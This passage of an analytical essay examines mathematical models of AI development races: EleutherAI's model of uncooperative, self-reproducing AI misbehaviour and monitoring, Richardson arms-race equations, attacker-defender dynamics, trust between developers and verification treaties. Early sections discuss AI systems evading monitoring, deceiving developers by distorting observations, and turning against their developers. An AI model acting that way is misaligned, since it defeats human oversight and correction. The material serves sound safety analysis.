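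EleutherAI base their value of k_u partly on the idea that if one pool finds a good strategy for spreading, the other can copy it, an argument they call weak. The model can end with an uncooperative share of 1.5%, 25% or 100%, depending on quantities that have little direct evidence behind them, so it is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting the outcome.

### What slowing down would do

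Using AI labour as the clock makes a pause awkward to study. If developers stopped adding AI labour, σ would stop too, and monitoring would make no progress however many years passed. Unless the modeller changes a setting by hand, the equations cannot represent Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that racing leaves less time for safety work at each level of capability.

The fix rate, ρ, is the obvious parameter to change, because it compares the doubling time of AI labour with the time developers take to halve a known problem. If AI labour doubled every 30 months instead of every 5, and developers kept fixing problems as fast as before, ρ would be six times as high. According to EleutherAI's results, that would be enough to keep the share below 10%. If developers also fixed problems six times more slowly, ρ would stay the same. The benefit of slowing down therefore depends on how much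 fixing would slow too, which the model doesn't specify.

### Warning signs

EleutherAI also tested whether observed misbehaviour, the only kind developers can see, could serve as an early warning. Of the sampled worlds, 35% ended well. When AI labour equalled human labour, some worlds had no more observed misbehaviour than today, and 60% of these ended well, compared with 29% of the rest. The same test predicted outcomes better when AI labour was five times human labour, with 79% of the worlds that passed ending well, compared with 22% of the rest.

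A low rate of observed misbehaviour never proves that the path is a good one, because for each good path in the samples there was a bad path whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good path's rate. A high observed rate is more informative. If developers observe misbehaviour in 20% of work, the true rate must be above 10%.

Sudden failures are easier to see than gradual ones. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a new generation of AI turns against its developers fairly abruptly. EleutherAI represent this as a jump in leakage to 90%. Observed misbehaviour then rises sharply before evasion has time to build up. Regaining control is much harder. At that level of leakage, even a 30-fold increase in both monitoring and fixing leaves the share just above 10%.

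### How far to trust the model

EleutherAI keep leakage constant, although they give a reason to expect it to rise. More capable systems may pursue broader goals, such as increasing a company's market share, which conflict more often with behaving well. They argue that treating all misbehaviour as self-reproducing already partly allows for this. But that assumption raises leakage from the start, so the model can't be used to study what would happen if alignment became harder partway through.

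The model also holds safety policy constant. In a real crisis, developers or governments might move staff and chips from building AI to controlling it, which would make the bad outcomes less likely. Other simplifications make the results more optimistic. When EleutherAI let leakage and self-reproduction vary by 40% over time, the share of good outcomes fell from 35% to between 20% and 27%, because a bad period can do lasting harm that a good period does not make up for.

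The equations are least reliable when the uncooperative share is large, because the uncooperative pool might then fight the cooperative one openly, and the cooperative pool might run out of capacity to suppress it. EleutherAI acknowledge this and treat the model as valid only while cooperative labour greatly outweighs the rest. Their central result of 25% is already in the range where they consider the model less informative. It is safer to conclude only that the share passes 10% under these settings, since the model is little guide to what happens next.

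One objection is that deceptive AI could make any such model useless by hiding the evidence. EleutherAI reply that a deceiver can more easily distort what developers observe than change how fast misbehaviour leaks and spreads. That is reasonable, but developers have to estimate those rates from what they observe, so distorted observations would lead to wrong settings.

EleutherAI found support for one prediction, that newer audits find more misbehaviour in the same models. In successive model cards, Anthropic has re-scored some older models with newer versions of Petri, a toolkit for auditing AI behaviour, and the scores tend to rise. The AI models that judge the results also changed, so stricter judging could explain part of the increase. Almost any mathematical model in which audits improve would give the same prediction. Confirming this prediction also doesn't test leakage or self-reproduction,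 the settings that matter most.

Repeating those audits could eventually provide better evidence. If new methods stopped finding more misbehaviour in an old model, developers would have a good estimate of its true rate. If the first audit found misbehaviour in 2% of tasks and later ones levelled off at 8%, the first would have caught a quarter of the misbehaviour, well below the 50% that EleutherAI assume. They recommend that companies preserve old models, audit tools and records of how developers used them, so that others can repeat the comparison.

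A harder test is their prediction that, if policy stays the same, observed misbehaviour will start to rise at an increasing rate as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. They expect researchers to find misbehaviour passing from one model to another at about the same time. If AI did most of that work and neither happened, the assumption that misbehaviour reproduces itself effectively would look much weaker.

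## Linking the rivals' decisions

The developer in the running example keeps the same safety share whatever others do. In a race, a developer may cut its safety work because a rival is ahead, and the rival may respond in turn. Richardson's arms-race equations are the classic way to model this link, and their outcome depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other.

### Richardson's two equations

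Two countries have arms x and y. In the notation that Smith uses,

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The reaction strengths k and l set how fast each country builds arms in response to the other's. The cost terms a and b slow a country's buildup as its own arms grow. The constants g and h represent grievances, which make a country arm even if its rival has no arms.

Suppose that both countries have a cost of 2, a grievance of 1 and the same reaction strength k. If they start with equal arms they stay equal, so each follows

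dx/dt = (k − 2)x + 1

With k = 1, the rate of change is 1 − x, so arms level off at 1. With k = 3, the rate is 1 + x, and arms grow without limit. Starting from zero, they reach 1.7 after one year, 19 after three and 147 after five. If the countries start with unequal arms, the difference shrinks over time, so each value of k still leads to the same outcome.

When the countries differ, stability depends on what one extra unit of arms sets off. If the first country keeps one more unit, the second eventually settles l/b units higher. That increase in turn supports k/a times as many extra units for the first country. A full round of reactions therefore multiplies the original unit by kl/(ab), and the rounds die out only if

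ab > kl

In the example, ab is 4. The race settles when both reaction strengths are 1, which makes kl 1, and runs away when both are 3, which makes kl 9. One country can react very strongly without causing a runaway, provided the other reacts weakly enough. Grievance doesn't appear in the condition, so doubling it in the stable race raises the final level from 1 to 2 but doesn't stop the race from settling.

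Smith notes that three countries may be unstable together even if each pair is stable. With a cost of 2, a grievance of 1 and a reaction strength of 1.5, two countries settle at an arms level of 2. With three such countries, each reacts to two rivals, so its total reaction strength is 3. This exceeds the cost of 2, so their arms grow forever.

### A poor fit to the data

Richardson tested the equations on the military spending of the two alliances that fought the First World War. Spending grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, which Richardson took as support for the equations. But as Smith points out, it could also have grown that way if each country's arms industry had pushed for more weapons regardless of the enemy, or if both sides had been responding to someone else.

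Later researchers estimated the equations from longer records. They had to choose what to count as arms, how to convert currencies and how long a reaction takes, and the results were sensitive to these choices. Researchers could keep trying combinations until one confirmed what they already believed. Even the cost term could stand for economic strain, the speed at which a country approaches the level it wants, or slow bureaucracy.

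Smith reports that most surveys of this work find little evidence of stable Richardson equations in spending data. India and Pakistan looked like an exception between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

### Countries that plan ahead

Critics also objected that Richardson's countries react only to a rival's current arms and do not anticipate what it will do next. In Brito and Intriligator's *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (1974), each country instead maximises its long-run wellbeing by dividing its resources between consumption and weapons. They based the value of weapons on a model of a missile war that includes the delay between launch and impact and each side's uncertainty about which enemy silos are already empty.

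Under their assumptions, there is a level of arms at which neither country wants to change course. Reviewing Brito's earlier work, they report that such an equilibrium is stable if both countries are short-sighted, as in Richardson's equations. It may not be stable if the countries use current trends to forecast each other's arms.

With a small change to Richardson's equations, forecasting can destabilize an arms race that would be stable if both countries reacted only to each other's current arms. Suppose each country reacts to the arms it expects its rival to have in n years, assuming that the rival keeps building at its current speed, and let k measure how strongly each country reacts. If one country speeds up by one unit a year, the other speeds up by kn units, the first responds with another (kn)² units, and so on. With k = 1, looking more than a year ahead makes each response larger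 than the last.

Richardson's equations also contain no decision to go to war. Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, used a missile-war model to study that decision and found that an arms race could lead to peace or to war, depending on the weapons each side had at the start and at the end. Disarming could also lead to either. We can therefore infer little about the danger of war from a runaway arms race in Richardson's equations unless a further model connects the two.

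### Where AI differs from weapons

AI capability does not wear out as weapons do. Chips fail and electricity costs money, but a training method that works this year will still work next year. If a and b are zero, so is ab, and any mutual reaction produces a runaway race. A modeller could instead apply the equations to spending, which does strain a budget. Spending could then settle at a steady level, but capability would keep rising as the results accumulated.

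AI discoveries also leak to rivals, who can copy them, whereas one country's tanks don't add to its enemy's arsenal. Copying and fear can look alike in an equation, because both make a follower's capability grow faster when its rival is strong. But copying stops helping once the follower has caught up, while fear can keep both sides building.

According to Smith, Brito and Intriligator later argued that Richardson's approach assumes constant or declining returns to scale. With increasing returns, a race can have several equilibria, the dominant side extends its lead in its chosen technology, and the weaker side has reason to switch to a different one. AI may have increasing returns if better AI speeds up AI research.

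### Containment and runaway

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model a race between a cyber-attacker and a defender who both use AI. The attacker has capability A. The defender has a stock of prevention P, built by removing or hardening the things an attacker could exploit. For example, it might take away an AI agent's permission to make large payments. The two stocks follow

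dA/dt = A(μe^(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = w − ξA

Without prevention, the attacker's capability, A, would grow at a rate μ and wear out at a rate δ. Prevention slows this growth by leaving less to exploit, and θ sets how much each unit of prevention slows it. The defender adds w units of prevention a year, but a more capable attacker finds new openings, which erode the stock of prevention, P, at a rate ξA. The hazard rate is proportional to Ae^(−θP).

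With the paper's illustrative numbers (μ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, θ = 1, w = 0.3 and ξ = 0.5), both stocks stay constant when A is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and P is ln(0.5/0.1), or about 1.61. This equilibrium is a saddle point, meaning that the system moves towards it from some directions and away from it in others. On one side of a line through this point, prevention builds up, the attacker's capability decays and the hazard falls towards zero. On the other side, the attacker erodes prevention faster than the defender can rebuild it, until none remains and the hazard grows without limit.

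Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives the position of the line. The table shows the highest starting capability the defender can contain, first with the paper's numbers and then with δ set to zero, which means capability never wears out.

| Prevention at the start | Limit if capability wears out | Limit if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.39 |

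Containment is much harder, but still possible, when the attacker's capability is durable. That capability levels off instead of decaying, while prevention keeps growing and the hazard still falls towards zero.

The line also depends on the assumption that the defender works at a fixed pace however serious the threat becomes. Suppose the defender instead added nA units of prevention a year, so that its effort grew with the attacker's capability. If n were greater than ξ, prevention would grow for as long as the attacker remained a threat, and every starting point would end in containment. A fixed pace may be realistic for an understaffed security team, but Nagaraj and Lee have not estimated it from data, and they describe all their numbers as illustrative.

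In a separate calculation, the attacker chooses how much capability to build, given the expected payoff. More prevention makes each attack less damaging and also gives the attacker less reason to build capability, so one extra unit of prevention cuts the harm by a factor of about 7.4 instead of 2.7. The defender can avoid the race altogether where it can delete a dangerous option, because no amount of capability lets an attacker exploit an option that no longer exists.

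### Adding a rival to the running example

The invented developer now gets a rival. Write ℓ for the leader's log capability minus the follower's. Both developers would spend half their effort on safety if they were level, but the follower cuts its safety share by κ (kappa) for each unit of lead, and the leader raises its own by the same amount:

leader's share = 0.5 + κℓ

follower's share = 0.5 − κℓ

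As in Armstrong and colleagues' game, a larger lead makes the leader safer. A lead of 1 makes the leader about 2.7 times as capable as the follower. At that lead, with κ = 0.2, the leader spends 70% of its effort on safety and the follower spends 30%.

Log capability grows at a yearly rate of 1 minus the safety share, so the lead changes at the follower's share minus the leader's:

dℓ/dt = −2κℓ = −0.4ℓ

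When both rivals react, the lead decays at 40% a year and halves every 1.7 years (ln 2/0.4). If only the follower reacts, the lead decays at 20% a year and halves every 3.5 years. The average safety share also falls, to 40% at a lead of 1, because the leader doesn't offset the follower's cuts.

The follower's capability-safety gap measures how far its safety falls behind its capability as it catches up. The gap stays constant at a safety share of one half. Each point moved from safety to capability widens it, because capability then grows faster and safety grows more slowly. The totals below are for a starting lead of 1.

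| Who reacts | Lead halves in | Average safety share at the start | Final change in follower's gap | Final change in leader's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.7 years | 50% | +1 | −1 |
| Follower only | 3.5 years | 40% | +2 | 0 |
| Leader only | 3.5 years | 60% | 0 | −2 |

If both developers begin with no gap and only the follower reacts, the follower ends up with systems about 7.4 times as capable as it can handle. Its hazard rate, at 0.02 per unit of gap, approaches 4% a year. With a larger κ, the follower would approach the final gap sooner, but the gap would be the same size because the follower has the same distance to make up.

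When both developers react, the average gap does not change, but the danger rises. The follower's hazard rate approaches 2% a year, and the leader's extra safety does not offset this because its hazard rate cannot fall below zero. The average safety share can therefore look adequate while one developer's hazard rate is rising.

Leaks would let the follower catch up with less harm to safety. Suppose that only the follower reacts and that copying adds 0.5 × ℓ a year to its log capability. The lead then halves in one year instead of 3.5, and the follower's gap widens by about 1.3 instead of 2 because it spends less time cutting safety. The gap still widens because the follower copies capability without the safety work that went with it.

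Compounding growth works the other way. With a growth exponent φ above the running example's value of 1, the more capable developer grows faster for the same effort. For small leads,

dℓ/dt is proportional to [0.5(φ − 1) − 2κ]ℓ

where the 0.5 is the share of effort each developer spends on capability when they are level. With κ = 0.2, the lead grows instead of shrinking if φ is above 1.8. If only the follower reacts, 2κ becomes κ and the threshold falls to 1.4. In that case the follower cuts safety and still falls further behind.

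The reaction rule also reaches a limit at a lead of 2.5, when the leader is about 12 times as capable as the follower, because the follower then has no safety work left to cut.

### Seeing the rival late

Developers may learn about each other's progress only when a new system comes out. Suppose both react to the lead as it stood τ years ago, perhaps because they rely on the same public test results:

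dℓ/dt = −0.4 × ℓ(t − τ)

If the delay is two years and the lead has long been steady at 1, the follower catches up after about 2.6 years. But both developers are still reacting to the old lead, so the follower keeps cutting safety and overtakes its rival. After about 4.6 years it is ahead by 0.3, making it about 35% more capable. The lead then swings back, and each later swing is smaller.

Whether the lead swings at all depends on the delay. A lead that shrinks without swinging has the form ℓ = e^(−qt). Putting this into the equation gives

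qe^(−qτ) = 0.4

The left side is greatest when q = 1/τ, where it equals 1/(eτ). A solution therefore exists only if 1/(eτ) is at least 0.4, which means a delay of at most 1/(0.4e), or about 0.9 years. With a longer delay, the lead oscillates.

At the point where swings neither shrink nor grow, the lead follows ℓ = cos(ωt). Then

−ω sin(ωt) = −0.4 cos(ωt − ωτ)

The two sides match if ω = 0.4 and ωτ = π/2, because shifting a cosine by a quarter of a cycle turns it into a sine. The delay is then π/(2 × 0.4), or about 3.9 years, and a full cycle takes nearly 16 years. With a longer delay, the swings grow until one developer's safety share reaches its limit of 0% or 100%. Halving κ doubles both thresholds, so developers that react more gently can tolerate older information.

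These thresholds assume that each developer's information about itself is as old as its information about its rival. A developer probably knows its own current capability. If only its view of the rival is out of date, the equation becomes

dℓ/dt = −0.2ℓ − 0.2 × ℓ(t − τ)

The lead can still oscillate if the delay exceeds about 1.4 years, but the swings now die out however long the delay is. Each developer also underestimates its rival, because the rival has grown since it was last observed. Both therefore overestimate their own position and spend more on safety. With a one-year delay, two equally capable developers settle at a safety share of about 58% instead of 50%. Armstrong and colleagues also found that ignorance can make a race safer, but here the effect disappears if developers allow for their rival's likely growth.

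### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

The running example assumes that a follower cuts safety. An experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some evidence on this. Pairs of online participants chose between safe moves and faster but riskier ones. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The participant with more progress at the end won a prize, but a setback could wipe out all of a participant's earnings from the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

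The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs, starting from the second round. The opponent's previous move was the strongest predictor of a participant's choice. If a participant had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe after the opponent played safe, that chance rose to about 70% after the opponent played unsafe.

That estimate may be too high, because some pairs may have played more unsafely than others throughout. A preregistered type of analysis allowed for this by giving each pair its own baseline. For participants who had just played safe themselves, the corresponding rise was only from 50% to 57%, narrowly missing the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

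The weaker link to race position held only in some situations. When both participants had just played safe, being one step behind raised the chance of an unsafe choice from 50% to about 57%, but this was barely significant even in the more favourable version of the analysis (p = 0.048). When a participant had just played unsafe and the opponent safe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again. When these differences in recent play were ignored, there was no overall tendency for people who were behind to take more risks.

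The game's rules may also have encouraged losing participants to play unsafe. Only those who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone certain to lose faced no extra risk from doing so. In reality, a company that is far behind can still cause a serious accident.

Participants played unsafe more often when the maximum risk was 10% than when it was 60% or 90%, by about a third of a standard deviation. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group only after seeing the first results.

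The experiment better supports an equation in which developers respond to a rival's recent conduct than one in which they respond to the size of the rival's lead. This support is limited because the choices also depended on earlier events in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the estimates as the effect of one move on the next.

### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also push companies towards more safety, if accidents lose them customers or money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, for example travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it has to pay a penalty. A safer chatbot lowers the agency's costs, which lets it sell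 more, partly by taking business from its competitors.

In this model, competing firms generally invest more in safety than they would if they all cooperated to maximise the industry's profit. Tsoy measures how similar the firms' products are on a scale from 0 to 1. With two firms and a similarity of 0.5, a firm that cuts its own costs gains about a third more than the industry as a whole. With five firms, it gains about 2.3 times as much as the industry.

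But more competition also weakens each firm's own incentive to invest in safety, because each firm has less business and so less to gain from reducing accidents. In Tsoy's formulas, going from two firms to five cuts a firm's gain from lower costs by about a third. Whether competition appears to help therefore depends on whether one compares the firms with a cooperating industry or with a market that has fewer firms.

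The AI provider may invest too little in safety, because its safety work benefits every firm that uses its AI model, but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. The provider is more like the developers in a race model than the travel agencies are, but it has no competitor in Tsoy's main model. We therefore can't infer from the results how two leading AI developers would respond to each other.

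Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that AI gives no firm a large enough advantage to drive the others out. The incentive works because the firm that deploys an unsafe chatbot bears the losses from its accidents. It would be much weaker for a disaster that mostly harmed other people.

A developer might therefore respond to competition by improving the kinds of safety its customers notice while cutting work on rarer and more serious dangers. The running example has only one safety stock, so it can't show both changes at once. If the follower raised its safety share by 0.2 for each unit of lead, while the leader kept its share at one half, the lead would double every 3.5 years and the follower's gap would shrink. If the follower's response had the opposite sign, the lead would shrink instead, and the available evidence does not establish which sign is right for the most serious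 risks.

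## Adding trust between developers

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, an opponent's last move predicted participants' choices better than their own position in the race did. The running example doesn't yet include this effect, because its developers react only to the size of the lead. Adding trust as a quantity that changes over time lets them react to each other's conduct. **Trust** (T) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much each developer expects the other to exercise restraint, which in the example means spending effort on safety instead of capability.

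### Trust, verification and belief

Verification means gathering evidence of what a rival is doing, for instance by inspecting its data centres. Trust is an expectation of what the rival will do, including where nobody can look. Verification can substitute for trust. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, makes verification central because the parties do not trust each other. Verification can also build trust, as repeated inspections find no violations. The trust equation below represents only this second effect.

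The main objection to modelling trust as a stock is that trust is a belief about a rival. A stock changes gradually, but a belief can collapse in an afternoon if a secret project comes to light. Every unit added to a stock also counts the same, whereas the same act by a rival can be strong evidence of trustworthiness or none at all, depending on whether an untrustworthy developer would have done it too.

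The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the belief-based view for relations between states. Wheeler (2008) cites Kydd's definition of trust as the belief that the other side would rather cooperate than exploit one's own cooperation. Wheeler objects that this reduces trust to self-interest, whereas trusting people means expecting them to do what is right even when they would gain by cheating. Kydd's definition is probably enough for a model of companies, but the objection matters in practice because a rival that holds back only out of self-interest may stop doing so when its incentives change, however good its record.

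In Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), rivals can reassure each other with costly signals, provided that trustworthy players will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 50% chance its rival is untrustworthy. If 80% of trustworthy rivals would make a certain concession but only 20% of untrustworthy ones would, seeing it lowers that probability to 20%. If the concession carries so little risk that every rival would make it, the probability stays at 50%. Kydd later used this reasoning to explain how Mikhail Gorbachev's often unilateral steps to disengage from Europe convinced American sceptics. In a model with a simple trust stock, by contrast, restraint adds the same amount of trust however much a developer risks by it.

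### How one mistake can start a race

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) builds on Kydd's work to study how mistakes affect trust. Each of two parties chooses between a peaceful and an aggressive action, here restraint and racing. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both show restraint and 0 if both race. If only one races, it gets g, which is less than 1, and the other gets −l. A normal party therefore prefers restraint if the other party shows it too, but a bad party always races.

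Let μ (mu) be the probability that the rival is bad. If both sides choose at once and a normal rival would show restraint, restraint is the better choice when

(1 − μ) − μl ≥ (1 − μ)g

which means that

μ ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l)

With the illustrative values g = 0.5 and l = 1, the limit is one third. If either developer's suspicion exceeds this limit, the two will race even though both would prefer restraint.

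Suppose instead that one developer moves first and the other responds to what it sees, but mistakes restraint for racing 5% of the time. The first developer can now show restraint at any suspicion up to 47%. The limit is higher because the rival would answer racing with racing, so the first developer would gain nothing by exploiting it. If mistakes are rare, restraint is easier to start when one side goes first.

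When a mistake does happen, it can do great damage. If the second developer began with a suspicion of 10%, Bayes' rule raises it to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 69%

The second developer now races when its turn comes to move first. The outcome depends on whether the first developer knows about the mistake. If it does, it understands why its rival is racing and keeps showing restraint until the rival sees that restraint correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal parties then end up at peace.

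If the first developer does not know, it sees a rival racing for no apparent reason. It allows for the chance of a mistake on either side, but its suspicion still rises to 53%, above the 47% limit. It then races too, and neither side tries restraint again, a situation Acemoglu and Wolitzky call a conflict trap.

They also study parties that remember only the latest move. These parties know that a long conflict could have begun with a mistake, so they try restraint again from time to time. With the numbers above, they try it every three periods, and some racing occurs in about 10% of periods. If mistakes are one-fifth as common, each one is stronger evidence of bad intent, so the parties wait 12 periods before trying again. The share of periods with racing therefore falls only to about 6%.

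These traps depend partly on the assumption that developers consider only the current period. A more patient developer might risk restraint now to earn trust for later, as Kydd's reassuring states do.

### Trust and hostility as stocks

Conflict researchers have modelled attitudes between nations as stocks for decades. Zinnes and Muncaster (1984) modelled hostile activity between nations along with grievance and fear of war, to predict when a war would start and how much hostility would trigger it. *The Dynamic Interactions of Hate, Violence and Economic Well-Being* (Appelbaum, 2024) treats each country's hate as a stock and its violence as a flow. In the model, hate and violence increase each other, and violence also slows economic growth, which raises hate further.

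Appelbaum treats hate this way because leaders can inflame it or calm it but cannot simply choose its level, so even a calculating government has to work with how it changes. The same may be true of trust between companies, which depends on staff contacts and past dealings that a chief executive cannot create quickly. In Appelbaum's model, hate and violence do not generally disappear in the long run, and the most likely equilibrium is a saddle point, so small differences can decide whether a conflict calms down or escalates.

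Modellers who use a trust stock disagree about how it recovers. In *Macroeconomic Dynamics of Assets, Leverage and Trust* (2015), a model of lending, the basic equation is

dT/dt = kT(1 − T)

Trust grows in proportion to the trust that already exists, so it never recovers from zero. With k = 1 per year, it takes 4.6 years to rise from 0.01 to 0.5. *The Trust-Building Game* (2025) uses a linear rule in which a fixed part of past trust persists and observed behaviour determines the rest.

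*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025) models trust between organisations that both cooperate and compete. In the model, trust erodes about three times faster than it builds, in line with behavioural research. Damage to a partner's reputation also limits how high trust can rise, so a badly damaged relationship cannot recover even if the partner cooperates consistently from then on.

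### The trust equation

The running example now gets its trust equation:

dT/dt = v s(1 − T) − b(1 − s)T

The verification rate v is how fast observed restraint builds trust, and the breach rate b is how fast observed racing destroys it. Restraint restores a fraction of the missing trust, 1 − T, and racing removes a fraction of the existing trust, T, so T stays between 0 and 1. To keep the example simple, the two developers have equal capability, the same safety share s and the same trust in each other. Neither has a lead, so the reaction rule from the previous section does not apply.

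If v and b are both 1 per year, the two terms containing sT cancel, leaving

dT/dt = s − T

Trust is then a running average of past safety shares, in which the share from a year ago counts 37% as much as today's. Intentions don't affect it, so a developer that slows down because it cannot buy enough chips, and moves its idle staff to safety, earns as much trust as one that chose to slow down. Trust also falls gradually. If both developers abandon all safety work when trust is 0.75, it is still 0.28 a year later.

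### A straight line and an S-curve

The safety share must in turn depend on trust, since a developer that expects restraint has less reason to hurry. Suppose that the share is 10% with no trust and rises in a straight line:

s = 0.1 + 0.7T

Trust stops changing when s = T, which gives 0.3T = 0.1 and T = 0.33. This is the only equilibrium, and it is stable.

The response could instead follow an S-shaped curve, with the same floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.8:

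s = 0.1 + 0.7T⁴ / (T⁴ + 0.4⁴)

Developers with this rule hardly react to small amounts of trust, change quickly around T = 0.4 and then level off.

| Trust | Safety share, straight line | Safety share, S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

On a graph with trust on the horizontal axis and the safety share on the vertical axis, a diagonal line marks the points where the two are equal. Trust rises wherever the response curve is above the diagonal, because developers behave better than their rivals expect, and falls wherever the curve is below it. The straight response starts above the diagonal and crosses it once. The S-curve drops below the diagonal at a trust of about 0.10, climbs back above it at 0.34 and drops below it again at 0.75.

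The low and high crossings are stable equilibria, and the middle one is a tipping point. Suppose a scandal breaks when trust is at 0.75. If the scandal cuts trust to 0.40, trust climbs back to 0.70 in about four years. If it cuts trust to 0.30, trust keeps falling and reaches 0.15 about three years later, even without another scandal. In the running example, the capability-safety gap shrinks at the high equilibrium and grows at the low one.

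Trust may collapse without a scandal. *Sudden Trust Collapse in Networked Societies* (da Gama Batista, Bouchaud and Challet, 2014) presents a network model in which small losses of trust spread and amplify each other. A well-connected network of confident members can suddenly become poorly connected, with wary members, without any major outside shock. The running example has no random fluctuations, so something outside the equations has to push trust past the tipping point.

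Giving each developer its own level of trust lets the model represent differences that the single number T hides. Suppose a false alarm cuts one developer's trust to 0.10 while the other's stays at 0.75. The second developer keeps up its safety work for a while, which slowly restores the first's trust. The second's own trust dips to about 0.5 before both return to 0.75. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's conflict trap begins with a similar mistake but ends in permanent racing, because each party in their model considers why its rival is racing, whereas trust in these equations depends only on an average of the rival's actions.

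### Why history can matter

With v and b unequal, trust stays constant when

s = T / (T + (v/b)(1 − T))

On the graph, raising v/b bends the diagonal downwards, so developers need less safety work to keep trust constant. At a ratio of about 1.52, the bent line just touches the lower part of the S-curve, near a trust of 0.20. Above that ratio, the low equilibrium and the tipping point disappear, and trust rises to more than 0.8.

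When the ratio falls again, trust stays at the high equilibrium until v/b reaches about 0.67, then drops from about 0.54 to 0.07. The table shows where trust settles as the ratio slowly rises and then slowly falls.

| v/b | S-curve, ratio rising | S-curve, ratio falling | Straight line, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
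| 1.4 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 1.6 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

Between 0.67 and 1.52, trust depends on its history as well as on present conditions, which engineers call **hysteresis**. This suggests that a temporary verification effort could have a permanent effect if it lasts long enough. Suppose that developers at the low equilibrium double v to 2 per year, while b stays at 1. Trust passes the tipping point after about three years. If the effort ends after four years, trust keeps rising to 0.75. If it ends after two, trust has reached only about 0.23 and falls back to its starting level.

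A binding minimum for safety work could have the same effect. Raising the floor of the S-curve from 0.1 to anything above about 0.17 removes the low equilibrium without any change in verification. A minimum of 20% would take trust past the old tipping point in about five and a half years, after which a government could drop the requirement. This assumes that rivals give a developer as much credit for legally required safety work as for voluntary work. On Kydd's view, they should give much less credit for required work, because an untrustworthy developer would obey the law too.

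These results all depend on the S-shape. With the straight line, every ratio has exactly one equilibrium, and trust returns to its old level when the effort ends. A gentler S may not be enough. If the exponent in the response is 2 instead of 4, two stable levels coexist only when v/b is between about 0.789 and 0.792, a range too narrow to matter.

Liebovitch, Naudot and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamics of two-actor cooperation-competition conflict models*, found the same kind of threshold in a model of two parties' feelings, which can be positive or negative. When the parties cooperate, a simple version of the equations is

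dx/dt = −mx + c tanh(y)

dy/dt = −my + c tanh(x)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. If the strength of the response, c, is less than m, both parties drift to a neutral state. If it is greater, they end up either both positive or both negative, depending on where they start. With m = 0.9 and c = 3, parties that start at 1 and −2 both end near −3.3. This is Richardson's condition for a runaway race with one change, because the curve levels off and so turns the runaway into a second resting place.

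Liebovitch and colleagues chose tanh because its output is roughly proportional to its input when feelings are small, it keeps large feelings from growing forever, and changing one sign switches the model from cooperation to competition. These are good mathematical reasons, but neither tanh nor the S-curve in the running example is based on measurements of how people respond.

There is some discouraging evidence about v/b. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* has trust eroding three times as fast as it builds. If the same were true of AI developers, v/b would be about 0.33, the high equilibrium would not exist, and trust would settle near 0.04. The ratio would have to double before high trust could last, and rise more than fourfold before developers could escape low trust. These multiples are rough because the two models use different equations, but they show that the equal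 rates in the running example are much more favorable to trust.

### Where verification could come from

Inspections reveal racing as well as restraint. If they made both equally visible, v and b would rise together, and trust would settle at the same level sooner. Verification raises the ratio when it mainly reveals restraint that rivals would otherwise have missed. This is plausible for AI, because a new product shows that a company has been building, but outsiders can't easily see that a company has no secret project.

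The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to make this visible. It would limit the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the upper limit would allow. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. It would ban clusters of more than 16 top-end chips (together worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to chips until tamper-resistant devices on the chips could take over some of the work.

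Chips are easier to monitor than ideas because they are expensive and specialised, and developers need thousands of them for a leading system. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms, since these let developers do more with each permitted run, but they acknowledge that new methods could make the agreement less effective. In the running example, v would be fairly high for restraint in computing and lower for restraint in research.

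They also say the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. Other proposals from 2026 are more modest. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes jointly develop the technical means. Fortune (2026) reported on a July letter about slowing AI that also called for international coordination to build the necessary tools. According to Fudan University, Anthropic has suggested a pause that would begin only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify one another's compliance.

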